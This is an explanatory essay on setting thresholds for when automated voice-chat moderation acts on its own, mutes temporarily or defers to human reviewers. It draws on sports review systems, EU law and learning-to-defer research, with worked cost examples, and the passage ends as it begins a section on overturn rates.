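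Older research suggests that the waiting rule targeted a real problem. According to *Soccer Offside Judgments in Laypersons with Different Types of Static Displays*, most studies of assistants' offside errors found more wrong flags than missing ones. However, researchers who examined 165 Premier League matches from 2007–08 found more missing flags.

IFAB allows assistant referees to delay an offside flag only when a player is about to score or has a clear run towards the opponents' penalty area. The Premier League's *Offside Delaying the flag / Deliberate play / Interference* adds that the offside judgment must be close. Assistants should flag at once if play is going out to the wing, if the attack is only a possibility, or if they are certain of the offside. An assistant who has waited must raise the flag if the attack ends in a goal or the attacking side keeps the ball.

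But players can get hurt during the wait. In May 2025, Taiwo Awoniyi of Nottingham Forest hit the goalpost while chasing a cross from a team-mate who had been offside. He had surgery for an abdominal injury, and doctors placed him in an induced coma. BBC's *Did 'late flag' offside law expose Awoniyi to serious injury?* lists earlier cases: goalkeeper Rui Patricio took a blow to the head in 2021 and needed 15 minutes of treatment on the pitch, and Manchester City's John Stones missed a month with an injured ankle. Keith Hackett, a former Premier League referee, argued that the delay exposes players to injury. Gardner's *PFA want games’ lawmakers to learn lessons from Taiwoo Awoniyi injury* reports that the players' union planned to raise the case with the game's lawmakers.

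The objection is sound because the original comparison was incomplete. It covered only a wrongly stopped attack and a wrongly allowed goal, and of these only the goal can be cancelled. But players can also be injured while play continues, and the referee cannot undo an injury such as a ruptured intestine. A later offside ruling doesn't cancel most misconduct either. Under IFAB's rules, a red card for a violent foul during the extra seconds still stands.

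The risk added by the delay is harder to estimate. Players also hit goalposts in legal attacks, and neither the BBC nor FIFA compares injury rates in those attacks with rates in attacks later flagged offside. A handful of serious cases shows that the harm is possible, but not how often an earlier flag would have prevented it.

Football has kept the principle but shortened the wait. Collina accepted that assistants had gone too far, and said there should be no doubt when an attacker is two metres offside. In FIFA's *A new experience* (2025), he acknowledged that players sometimes run 40 metres before a flag goes up and may get injured. In response, FIFA introduced a faster version of its tracking system that alerts officials to clear offsides in real time. Harder cases still go to the VAR first, as FIFA explained before the 2025 Club World Cup.

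At the 2026 World Cup, semi-automated offside technology sent an alert straight to the assistant referee's earpiece if a player was more than 10 centimetres offside, according to TNT Sports' *Updated semi-automated offside technology will be introduced at World Cup* (2026). The assistant still decided when to raise the flag and could keep it down if the system seemed to have malfunctioned, as Complete Sports' *FIFA to use new VAR technology at 2026 World Cup* (2026) reported. FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026) said the change was partly meant to reduce the risk of injury. It also noted that the system could detect a player's position but could not decide whether someone who never touched the ball had interfered with play.

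This seems like the right fix. In Awoniyi's case, the offside player was the one who crossed the ball, so a quick alert about his position could have stopped play before the collision. A voice platform can similarly settle its clearest cases early and hold only the doubtful ones for the longer review. It should also list what could happen while a flagged conversation stays open. If a stranger is pressing a child for an address, the child may give it in the next sentence, and a reviewer who closes the conversation ten minutes later cannot undo the disclosure.

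### A rule for the time in between

The cost of a wrong interim action has two parts:

cost = (harm per minute × minutes until correction) + harm that the correction cannot repair

The same sum applies when the system wrongly does nothing. Most of the harm from a mistaken mute builds up until it is reversed, because the speaker misses more of the conversation each minute. With a mistaken call to the police, nearly all the harm remains after the correction, since calling back an hour later does not undo the officers' visit or the fear it caused. Faster review therefore helps a great deal with mistaken mutes but much less with mistaken police calls.

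A working rule is to choose the interim action that is easier to reverse if it proves wrong, limit how long it lasts, and decide in advance what happens if the reviewer never answers. Reversibility cannot settle every case, because a small harm to thousands of innocent people may outweigh a rare permanent one. Weighing such harms means setting thresholds using numerical estimates of how likely and how serious each mistake is.

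Limiting the length of a mute reduces the harm from false alarms, even if the classifier's accuracy stays the same. If each of the 999 false alarms in the earlier illustration muted a different speaker for five minutes, those speakers would lose about 83 hours of speaking time in total. If the mutes lasted until a reviewer arrived eight hours later, they could lose almost 8,000 hours.

The operator can also take a narrower action until a human reviews the case. If one player may have threatened another, the system can stop those two from hearing each other while both continue to talk to their friends. This prevents most of the harm that a mute would prevent, and the speaker loses much less if he was only talking about a house in the game.

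The last part of the rule, what to do if the reviewer doesn't answer, is the easiest to forget. Football can manage without a time limit on video reviews because the referee, two teams and a stadium are waiting for the answer. A reviewer with a voice clip in a queue is under no such pressure. If the video assistant referee cannot continue and no qualified replacement is available, the match goes on without video review. There is always a decision to fall back on because the referee has had to make a proper one each time.

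World Rugby's guideline gives the reviewer eight minutes but has no rule for a missing answer. The yellow card serves as a fallback because it expires after ten minutes. Near the end of a match, even a prompt review can come too late to affect play. According to *Dan Sheehan Red Card Ireland Rugby* (Price, 2026), Ireland's Dan Sheehan received a yellow card in the 74th minute against South Africa in November 2026, and the review officer upgraded it only after the final whistle. By then, the upgrade could affect only his next match.

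A mute should expire by default. The reviewer can still hear the clip later, clear the speaker's record or impose a longer penalty. An account restriction should also lapse after a stated period unless a person renews it, though the operator may want to send the case to a second reviewer first. If a message is held, the platform could tell the sender that it has not gone through and let them edit or withdraw it. The platform could then release the message at the deadline unless the suspected harm is severe.

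If penalties expire by default and the night shift is too small, people who really did threaten someone will be unmuted without a review, and regular offenders may learn which hours are safest. If penalties continue by default, innocent people will stay muted because there are too few reviewers, and the company will have little reason to hire more. Continuing penalties is worse for most muted speakers, because most of them are innocent. Under either rule, the operator should count every case that times out, since a rising number shows that the promised review is no longer happening.

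A system that flags a possible emergency should keep asking for human review until someone takes the case, and must not let the request expire. If it asks one person whether to call the police and gets no reply within two minutes, it should ask another. An operator that cannot staff this chain of reviewers should not build a system that depends on it, and should tell users plainly that nobody is watching for emergencies.

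### Where the law limits the choice

European Union law mostly restricts how final an automated decision can be. It generally allows a short interim action if a person can review the case afterwards.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A five-minute mute would probably not count as significant, but closing the account that provides someone's income might.

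Adding a person who approves every automated recommendation may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act is more specific about moderation. Online platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about decisions such as removing their content or suspending their accounts. Qualified staff must supervise how platforms handle complaints, and platforms may not decide them by automated means alone. The duty has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and generally since 17 February 2024. Most small companies are exempt. Private voice calls may also fall outside it, because the Act defines an online platform as a service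 that stores information and spreads it to the public.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to override the output or stop the system, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Ordinary chat moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but emotion recognition is, so a tool that infers anger or intention from a speaker's voice could count as high-risk.

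The AI Act's original timetable applied Article 14 to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and allowing until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Operators should check the consolidated text of the Act for the date in force before planning.

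## Setting the threshold for asking a human

An automated system should ask a person to decide when its own likely mistakes would cost more than a review. In full, it should defer if

expected cost of the machine's error > cost of the review + expected harm during the wait

Suppose a wrong decision does 100 units of harm, waiting for a review does 10 on average, and the review itself costs the equivalent of 5. The system should defer whenever its chance of being wrong is above 15%. If reviewers also make mistakes, the expected harm from those mistakes should be added to the 15 units for waiting and review, which raises the threshold. The main difficulty is estimating these quantities, because the wait depends on how many cases are already in the queue, and the operator has to find out how often the system is wrong.

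### From the reject option to learning to defer

The oldest version of the rule, from C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, does not account for the reviewer. It applies to recognition machines that may decline to answer instead of guessing, an ability engineers call the reject option. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a fixed penalty of c, the machine should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.1, for example, it should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

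A fixed price makes sense if whoever takes over is equally good at every case, but a moderator may recognise a regional insult at once and be lost on a piece of gaming slang. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the fixed price with the expert's own chance of error. If mistakes cost the same whoever makes them, and the review itself is free, the system should defer when

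P(the expert is right about this case) ≥ P(the machine's best answer is right)

Low confidence is a poor reason for a machine to defer if the moderator would do no better. A machine with a 70% chance of being right should keep a case that the moderator would get right only 60% of the time. Even at 95%, it should hand over the case if the moderator would be right 99% of the time.

Researchers call this approach learning to defer, because a program learns from past cases both how to answer and when to pass a case on. Mozannar and Sontag train one model with an extra output that means "defer". For a training case whose true label is y, the model's loss is

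loss = −log q(y) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

Here q is the share the model gives to each output, and the shares add up to 1. At the minimum, each label's share is the probability that the label is correct, and the "defer" share is the probability that the expert is right, all scaled by the same factor. Picking the largest share therefore applies the rule above.

Learning both tasks together helps most when the model is too simple to handle every case. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is always right about the larger group. A simple model trained on all the cases may fit neither group. If it learns to defer at the same time, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. A moderation model trained without considering the reviewers may likewise use its limited capacity on clips the reviewers would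 have judged well anyway.

### Asking for a fact instead of a decision

Handing the whole decision to a human can throw away the machine's useful information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a patient who has one of four conditions, determined by two yes-or-no facts. A program can see one fact from the patient's vital signs, and a doctor learns the other by talking to the patient. Each fact rules out two of the four conditions, so the program or the doctor alone would be right half the time.

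No rule for choosing whether the program or the doctor decides can produce the right answer more than half the time, because each is missing a fact. If the doctor gives the program the fact it lacks, the program can identify the condition every time.

The remark about the other player's house is a similar case. The program may have the speaker's tone and record of warnings, but a moderator who plays the game can see in a few seconds whether the two players were in the middle of a raid. Asking the moderator that one question could take much less time than a full review.

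Reviewers can answer only a limited number of questions, so Pugnana and colleagues also work out which cases to ask about. For each case, the system estimates its expected loss with and without the human's answer. If reviewers have time for 5% of cases, the system should ask about the 5% where the answer would reduce expected loss most, leaving out any where it would not help. These are not always the most uncertain cases, since some clips would stay ambiguous whatever the moderator said.

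The four-condition example is extreme, because the doctor has none of the program's information. A moderator who can see the program's evidence can combine it with their own and make the decision. Asking the moderator only for a fact also leaves the final decision with the program, so it is not deferral. If someone has a right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR, a moderator who only answered a question about a raid would probably not satisfy it.

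### Four bands in a worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule produces thresholds. A program flags a speaker for possible abuse when 20 minutes of the session remain.

- An abusive speaker does 10 units of harm a minute until somebody stops them.
- Muting an innocent speaker costs 2 units a minute.
- Permanently removing an innocent speaker costs 300.
- A review costs 5, arrives after 10 minutes and is always right. The reviewer removes an abusive speaker and lifts any mute on an innocent one.

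The platform reviews every mute. Let p be the probability that the speaker is abusive. If the program ignores the flag, the expected cost is p × 10 × 20, or 200p. If it leaves the speaker alone and asks for a review, any abuse lasts only 10 minutes, so the expected cost is 5 + 100p. The table gives the expected cost of all four options, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Action | Expected cost | p = 0.02 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.99 |
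|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 200p | **4** | 20 | 100 | 198 |
| Leave alone and review | 5 + 100p | 7 | **15** | 55 | 104 |
| Mute and review | 5 + 20(1 − p) | 24.6 | 23 | **15** | 5.2 |
| Remove finally | 300(1 − p) | 294 | 270 | 150 | **3** |

Each threshold is the value of p at which two neighbouring options cost the same:

- 200p = 5 + 100p gives p = 0.05.
- 5 + 100p = 5 + 20(1 − p) gives p = 1/6, or about 0.167.
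- 5 + 20(1 − p) = 300(1 − p) gives p = 275/280, or about 0.982.

The program should therefore ignore the flag below 0.05, leave the speaker alone but ask for a review between 0.05 and 0.167, mute the speaker and ask for a review between 0.167 and 0.982, and remove the speaker as a final decision above 0.982.

Muting is justified well below even odds because abuse does five times as much harm per minute as a wrongful mute. Final removal needs near certainty because skipping the review saves only 5 units, while removing an innocent speaker does 280 units more harm than a ten-minute mute. In the earlier illustration with Roblox's error rates, about one flagged speaker in 17 had broken the rules. A flag alone would therefore put p at about 0.058, just high enough to justify a review but too low for a mute.

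A longer wait makes reviews less useful. If the review takes w minutes, leaving the speaker alone and reviewing has an expected loss of 5 + 10wp, which is lower than the loss from ignoring the flag only when p is above 5/(200 − 10w). That threshold is 0.05 for a ten-minute wait and 0.1 for 15 minutes. The threshold for muting stays at 1/6 however long the wait, because each minute adds 10p to the expected loss without a mute and 2(1 − p) with one. At 17 minutes the two thresholds meet, and leaving the speaker alone during a review stops being worthwhile, because any p too low to justify a mute is also too low to justify a review.

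A reviewer who makes mistakes changes the bands at both ends. Suppose the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the speaker is abusive. A muted innocent speaker then has a 10% chance of being permanently removed, which adds 30 to the expected loss. An abusive speaker has a 10% chance of being unmuted for the last ten minutes, which adds 10. The expected loss from muting and reviewing is now 5 + 50(1 − p) + 10p. This equals the expected loss from final removal when p is about 0.942, down from 0.982.

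The change at the lower end is larger. Ignoring the flag now has the lowest expected loss until p reaches about 0.229, and leaving the speaker alone while a review is pending is never the best option. Review exposes speakers who are probably innocent to the risk of permanent removal, because the reviewer has the power to impose it. The operator could reduce this risk by requiring a second reviewer to agree before any permanent removal.

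The result also depends on which actions the operator considers. If the platform allowed a mute for the whole session without a review, the expected loss would be 40(1 − p). This is lower than the expected loss from muting with a review when p is above 0.75, and lower than that from permanent removal at any p below 1. Permanent removal does worse because the calculation counts only harm in this session and omits the later harm that removal is meant to prevent. An operator who wants to justify permanent removals has to estimate that later harm and include it.

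### When the wait depends on the queue

The wait in a real review queue depends on how many cases are ahead, rather than staying fixed at ten minutes. If reviewers clear six cases a minute, a new case waits 10 minutes behind 60 others and 17 minutes behind 102. The flag with a p of 0.058 would be worth reviewing only if it had no more than about 68 cases ahead of it. Even that limit is too high, because the calculation leaves out the delay that each new case causes for those arriving after it.

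Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include both effects. Their model runs in rounds:

1. A question arrives, and a language model answers it. The answer comes with a confidence level, such as how many of 20 attempts gave the same answer.
2. The system accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue for human experts.
3. The experts clear a random number of waiting questions before the next round.
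4. The operator pays an error cost for each wrong answer the system accepted, a review cost for each question it deferred, and a holding cost for each question still waiting.

After the last round, the operator keeps paying holding costs until the experts have emptied the queue. The best policy is to defer when the language model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

threshold = 1 − (marginal cost of deferring ÷ error cost)

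The marginal cost of deferring is the review cost plus the expected increase in future costs from adding a question to the queue. The system can calculate it by working backwards from the last round. Saketos and colleagues prove that this cost never falls as the queue gets longer, so the threshold never rises.

The threshold for the last round can be calculated by hand. Suppose the holding cost is 1, the review cost is 2 and the error cost is 40, and the experts clear one question per round with probability 0.5, so that clearing a question takes two rounds on average. If b questions are already waiting, a new one makes the queue one question longer until the experts have cleared b + 1 questions, which takes 2(b + 1) rounds on average. The new question adds no holding cost in the round when it arrives, so the expected extra holding cost is 2b + 1. Adding the review cost gives a marginal cost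 of 2b + 3 and a threshold of 1 − (2b + 3)/40.

With an empty queue, the system defers any answer that has less than a 92.5% chance of being right. The threshold falls to 77.5% with three questions waiting and to 52.5% with eight. With eight waiting, the system would therefore accept an answer with a 60% chance of being right, which it would have sent to an expert when the queue was shorter. With 19 waiting it would defer nothing, because even an answer that was certain to be wrong would do less harm than the extra delay.

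The model assumes that the experts are always right, which makes deferral look better than it would be with real moderators. It also assigns the same holding cost to every waiting question. In the voice example, the holding cost per minute is 10p if the speaker can still talk and 2(1 − p) if the program has muted them, so a platform would need to use the cost of the interim action it has chosen.

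Saketos and colleagues tested their method with small language models on questions from school mathematics, mathematics competitions and medical exams. They used the known correct answers in place of expert responses, so no human reviewers took part. They measured regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy for a system given the true accuracies from the start.

One test on the medical questions compared two versions of the same learning method, one that took the queue into account and one that ignored it unless it was full. When the experts had a 20% chance of clearing a question in each round, the version that ignored the queue had a regret of about 8,600 over 50,000 rounds, and the other had a regret of 36. Each error counted as a loss of 1, so ignoring the queue was as bad as giving about 8,600 extra wrong answers. When the experts cleared every question immediately, the two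 versions had the same regret.

Accounting for the queue matters less when the system rarely needs help. In one of nine combinations of model and question set, the model was right 95% of the time, the queue was almost always empty, and one of the methods that ignored the queue did nearly as well as the others. A good threshold also cannot make up for a shortage of experts. In a separate simulation, raising the chance of clearing a case in each round from 0.2 to 1 increased the share of correct final answers from 77% to 99%.

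### An immediate decision with a possible review

In the expert model, a deferred question waits without any interim action. A post on a social network is either visible or hidden while it waits, so the platform has to decide which. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) treats this decision as separate from whether to ask for a review. It cites Facebook's 2023 figures of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers. That is about four million posts per reviewer each month, so reviewers can never check most posts.

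When a post arrives, the program first keeps it up or takes it down, whichever has the lower expected loss. It then estimates the expected loss from that decision over the post's lifetime if nobody corrects it. If this loss, multiplied by a scaling factor, is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting for review, the program adds the post to the review queue. If a reviewer later finds that the decision was wrong, the reviewer reverses it.

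For example, suppose half of all text posts do 1 unit of harm per period and the other half do 1 unit of good. Leaving one up or taking it down then has an expected loss of 0.5 per period. Suppose 95% of videos do 1 unit of harm per period and the rest do 1 unit of good. Taking a video down has an expected loss of only 0.05 per period, because it is wrong for one video in 20. Suppose also that both kinds of post last 500 periods and that the program uses the scaling factor that Lykouris and Weng recommend for two kinds of post. The program then sends a text post for review when seven or fewer text posts are waiting, but sends a video only when no other video is waiting.

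This differs from the usual practice, which is to take down posts that score above one fixed threshold, keep posts that score below another, and send everything between the two for review. Fixed thresholds can work while traffic is steady. Suppose five clips a minute fall in the review range and the team can review six. If a tournament doubles the traffic, ten clips a minute arrive and the queue grows by four a minute. After an hour, 240 clips are waiting and a new clip waits 40 minutes. Reviewers then spend their time on sessions that have already ended, while live abuse waits behind them. In a quiet hour, only two clips a minute might fall in the review range, and the team would have time to spare while clips just outside the range went unchecked.

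Lykouris and Weng prove that sending every post to reviewers can fail as badly as sending none. In their example, one post arrives per period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. The queue grows until each new post waits longer than its lifetime, and from then on the reviews prevent no harm.

They also simulated a platform where staffing kept changing, with nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and then two for 1,000. Their method's loss stayed close to that of an idealised benchmark with the same reviewing capacity. Fixed rules did much worse, as did a policy that adjusted to expected traffic and staffing but ignored the actual queue. A staffing forecast is therefore a poor substitute for checking how many cases are waiting now. Like the expert model, this one assumes reviewers never make mistakes.

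### Learning only from reviewed cases

The thresholds depend on how accurate the system is at each confidence level, which the operator usually has to learn from reviews. But humans review only the cases the system defers, so the operator doesn't find out whether the answers it accepted were right.

If a program decides when to ask for review based on how often reviewers have agreed with it, a few lucky judgments early on can permanently inflate its estimate of its own accuracy. Suppose the program classifies "I know where your house is" as harmless, and reviewers agree the first three times. Its estimated accuracy on such remarks may rise to 100%, and it may stop sending them for review. If the fourth remark is a real threat, no reviewer hears it, so the estimate stays the same.

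Saketos and colleagues tested a version of their system that relied on the average accuracy in reviewed cases. Over 100 runs with one small model on competition mathematics, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. Some runs happened to begin with accurate estimates, but in others an overestimate stopped the reviews that would have corrected it. The runs that deferred less generally had more regret, so a falling number of reviews can look like progress when the system has stopped learning.

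The remedy is to assume the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. In a run of 100,000 rounds, three correct answers out of three would count as an accuracy of only about 1%, and a hundred out of a hundred would count as 87%. With a threshold of 77.5%, the system would keep asking a human until it had seen about 55 correct answers in a row. This caution uses more reviews early on, but regret then grows much more slowly. Between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds, regret grew 1.6 to 4.4 times with the cautious methods and about ten times with the method that relied on averages.

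This kind of caution is not always enough. In an example from Lykouris and Weng, a platform has the mixed text posts described above and the videos that are 95% harmful, but no evidence yet about the videos. Texts stay up much longer than videos, so a wrong decision about a text does more harm and the queue for texts is always longer. The program sends reviewers to the longest queue, so even with generous assumptions about the value of reviewing a video, they almost certainly never see one. The program's estimate of the harm from videos stays at zero, and it keeps them all up, at an average loss of 0.95 per period. Taking them down would have reduced that loss to 0.05.

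The two results differ because the systems learn different things from reviews. In the expert model, the system learns only when to trust the language model's answers, which stay the same. On the social network, the program also learns which posts to take down, so one review can improve thousands of later decisions. A rule based only on the current post leaves out that benefit. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a small priority queue for kinds of post that the program cannot yet classify with confidence. The queue holds one post at a time, so it takes up little of the reviewers' capacity. A moderation platform has the same problem whenever a new game or slang term appears. It should reserve some reviews for unfamiliar material, in addition to reviewing an audit sample.

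### When reviewers tire

A threshold that suits a reviewer early in the morning may be wrong by noon, because the reviewer's accuracy can fall. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases early in the morning and 71.70% late in the morning. Mou and colleagues also looked at people who labelled simple pictures of things like cats and trucks. Nine of them became more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session, although all nine had passed attention checks.

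The rule from learning to defer still applies, but the expert's chance of being right now depends on the time. In the worked example, a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time should see speakers with a p between 0.229 and 0.942. If tiredness doubles the error rate to 20%, the range shrinks to between about 0.327 and 0.896. The program would then ignore more possible abuse and permanently remove more people without a review. Narrowing the range gives the lowest expected loss if nothing else can change, but giving the reviewer a break or calling in a colleague would be better than letting the program make more final decisions because the staff are tired.

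Mou and colleagues built a system that takes account of whether the reviewer was right about recent cases. In tests on everyday pictures, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than standard learning to defer. The reviewers were simulated, although the accuracy of some of them changed in the way real people's had.

This is harder in a live system, because somebody has to establish whether the reviewer was right. The system can also measure a reviewer's performance only on the cases it defers. If it stops sending cases to someone who has just made several mistakes, it may not detect that they have improved after a break. An operator could avoid this by giving every reviewer a few clips each hour whose correct answer a panel has already agreed on.

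### Checking that the probabilities are right

All these thresholds assume that the model's scores are calibrated. For example, about 90% of the clips that score about 0.9 should be abusive. Many models produce scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but are not calibrated.

Suppose the program in the worked example gives a speaker a score of 0.99, but only 90% of speakers with that score are abusive. The program calculates an expected loss of 3 units from final removal, so it removes the speaker. The true expected loss is 30 units, compared with 7 for muting the speaker and asking for a review.

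Saketos and colleagues found errors of this size on medical questions. All 20 of a model's attempts sometimes gave the same answer, which would suggest complete certainty, but these unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for a smaller one. A system that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much regret as the best learning method. On competition mathematics, however, a third model's scores were nearly calibrated, and over 100,000 rounds, trusting them worked slightly better than learning from reviews. Because the same kind of score can be reliable for one task and misleading for another, an operator has to test it on its own cases.

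A short test has four steps:

1. Group recent clips by score, with narrow groups around each threshold.
2. Pick clips at random from every group, including groups that the system never sends for review.
3. Have a panel judge them without seeing the scores.
4. In each group, compare the average score with the share of clips that the panel found abusive.

If the share of clips that the panel finds abusive at a given score differs from that score by more than chance would explain, the operator can replace the score with that share. For example, if only 70% of the clips that score around 0.9 are abusive, the program should treat a score of 0.9 as 0.7.

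The highest threshold needs the most evidence. In the worked example, final removal makes sense only if fewer than about 1.8% of the speakers in that group are innocent. Even if the panel finds no innocent speakers, it has to check about 167 clips before the operator can be 95% confident that the share is below that limit. An operator that cannot collect that many clips should not let the program make final removals. Near the lowest threshold, if 5% of a 400-clip sample is abusive, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

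Calibration can also fail when abuse becomes more or less common. If one clip in a hundred broke the rules instead of one in a thousand, perhaps during a heated tournament, the Roblox flag with a p of 0.058 would have a p of about 0.38, high enough to justify a mute in the worked example. The operator should repeat the test whenever the model, the game or the players change, and should test each language separately, because scores that are too high in one language and too low in another can look calibrated on average.

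Even perfectly calibrated scores can be useless for choosing which clips a person should hear. If one clip in a thousand is abusive, a program that gives every clip a score of 0.001 is calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish the abusive clips from the rest.

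## How cases are picked for review, and what overturn rates mean

An operator learns how often its system is wrong mainly from reviewed cases, so its estimate depends on how those cases are picked. In football's video trials, the roughly 600 corrections were about three-quarters of the formal reviews but only 6% of the incidents checked. Neither percentage measures the share of all refereeing decisions that were wrong, because video officials never check most fouls and throw-ins.

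An overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that are reversed, while an error rate is the share of all decisions, reviewed or not, that are wrong. The two rates can differ widely, and the difference can be measured in baseball because cameras track every pitch, including the ones nobody challenges.

### Three routes to a reviewer

A case can reach a reviewer because the affected person challenges the decision, a program or an official flags the case, or the operator picks it at random.

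| Route | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Errors that hurt someone who noticed and thought it worth asking | Errors that nobody noticed, or that the victim let go |
| Flag | Errors that look doubtful to the program or official, even if nobody complained | Confident mistakes, and mistakes the flagger shares |
| Random draw | Every kind of error, in proportion to how common it is | Most individual errors, because it covers few cases |

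Challenges can bring in knowledge that only the person affected has. A player muted for saying "I know where your house is" knows whether he meant a house in the game. In baseball, every wrong call also hurts one side, and someone on that side is there with the right to object. Voice chat lacks this balance. A wrongly muted speaker at least knows about the mute, but a listener receives no decision to appeal when the program misses a real threat.

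Flagging decisions for review can find errors that nobody complained about, and it can be very efficient. Football referees reverse about 95% of the decisions they review at the monitor, largely because the video assistant referee has already filtered out the sound ones. But a classifier that flags only its uncertain decisions will miss the mistakes it made with high confidence. A second program, trained differently, may catch some of them.

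Operators can estimate an error rate from a random sample of cases because the sample resembles the whole. Random review does little for individuals, though. If an operator reviews one mute in a thousand, it doesn't help the other 999 speakers. Most operators need all three routes and should keep the results separate, since a reversal means something different in each.

### Two challenges per team

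Under Major League Baseball's challenge rules (MLB, 2025), each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed, so it can go on correcting calls as long as it is right. The batter, pitcher or catcher must request a review immediately after the call by tapping his cap or helmet, and nobody may help him decide. A team that enters an extra inning with no challenges left gets one for that inning.

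In the 2026 season, players made 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 per game, and the system overturned 5,686 calls, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Catchers probably have the best view, since they receive the ball in front of them, while pitchers are about 60 feet away.

A limited supply makes people selective because a failed challenge has a price. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, worked out what that price should be. Let G be the number of runs a team can expect to gain if the call is reversed, and L the runs it can expect to lose later from having one challenge fewer. If q is the chance of success, a challenge is worthwhile when

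qG > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L ÷ (G + L)

Two first-inning pitches show how much the confidence a player needs before challenging can vary. Starling Marte of Kansas City took a called third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base. Tracking data put the pitch outside the strike zone, but he did not challenge. A successful challenge would have gained 0.782 runs and a failed one would have lost 0.090, so he needed to be only 10.3% sure the call was wrong. Nathaniel Lowe of Cincinnati successfully challenged the first pitch he saw, with nobody on base. He gained 0.032 runs but risked losing 0.085, so he should have been at least 72.6% sure. Marte probably should have challenged, and Lowe may have been wrong to challenge even though he succeeded.

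How sure a player should be before challenging a call also depends on how many challenges and innings are left. For a first-inning correction worth 0.10 runs, a home batter should be at least 47% sure if his team has two challenges and 61% sure if it has one. Late in the game, saving a challenge is worth little, so it makes more sense to challenge a call that is unlikely to be overturned.

Players appear to follow the second part of this advice better than the first. In part-season figures from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, teams with both challenges left won 60% of their challenges in the first inning and 36% in the ninth. Different pitchers and higher stakes could account for some of the drop. But *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared calls that looked equally likely to be overturned and found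 that having one challenge left instead of two made only a modest difference to whether players challenged, mostly on calls that already looked worth challenging.

A platform covered by the EU's Digital Services Act cannot simply copy baseball's limit of two challenges, because its users have a right to complain free of charge. Article 23 has the closest equivalent to losing a challenge. It requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often submit plainly unfounded ones. That seems a better rule for moderation, because a user who has used up his appeals could lose his account with no remedy, while a batter who loses a challenge gives up only a small advantage.

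### Challenging as a skill

When players choose which calls to challenge, some choose much better than others. With the same rules and cameras for both teams, Cincinnati gained a net 16.8 runs from challenges over the season while Cleveland lost 13.4, according to Baseball Savant figures that the Associated Press reported.

A catcher can have a high success rate and still add little value if he leaves most wrong calls unchallenged. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81% of his challenges, the best record among catchers who made at least 75, but Baseball Savant rates him the least valuable challenger of any catcher because he contested only 27% of the wrong calls he could have had overturned. Jonah Heim, the highest-rated catcher, gained 53% of the runs available to him, compared with 40% for the average catcher.

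Pipping-Gamón and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested their rule on 983 games from the second half of the season. These results are modelled, with the recorded pitches held fixed and without replaying the games.

| | What players did | What the rule would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges per game | 4.59 | 6.14 |
| Overturn rate | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Runs recovered per game | 0.452 | 0.536 |

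Under the rule, more challenges fail than succeed, yet it still recovers 18.5% more. A team that judged players by their challenge success rate would teach them to let errors go unchallenged. A platform could make a similar mistake by treating a falling overturn rate on appeals as a sign of improvement, because the rate also falls if more people appeal on weaker grounds.

Success also depends on how many errors there are to find. Sports Info Solutions' *Bad Pitch Framers Lead in ABS Challenge Success* points to catchers who are poor at framing, which means receiving a pitch so that it looks like a strike. These catchers lose more borderline calls, so they have more to win back. Tyler Stephenson of Cincinnati, one of the weakest framers since 2022, had won 32 of 42 challenges at the time. Likewise, a group of users may have a high success rate on appeal because they are good at appealing or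 because the program makes more errors against them.

On a platform, appeals are likely to favor people who know the rules and have time to argue. A streamer with a manager can write a careful complaint, while a 12-year-old may not understand the notice. In baseball this inequality is part of the entertainment, and MLB says players strongly preferred challenges to having the machine call every pitch. Neither reason applies to moderation, so a platform should look for errors in the cases of users who never appeal.

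### Why 54% overturned does not mean 54% wrong

The system overturns 54% of challenged calls, but the share of all calls that umpires get wrong is very different.

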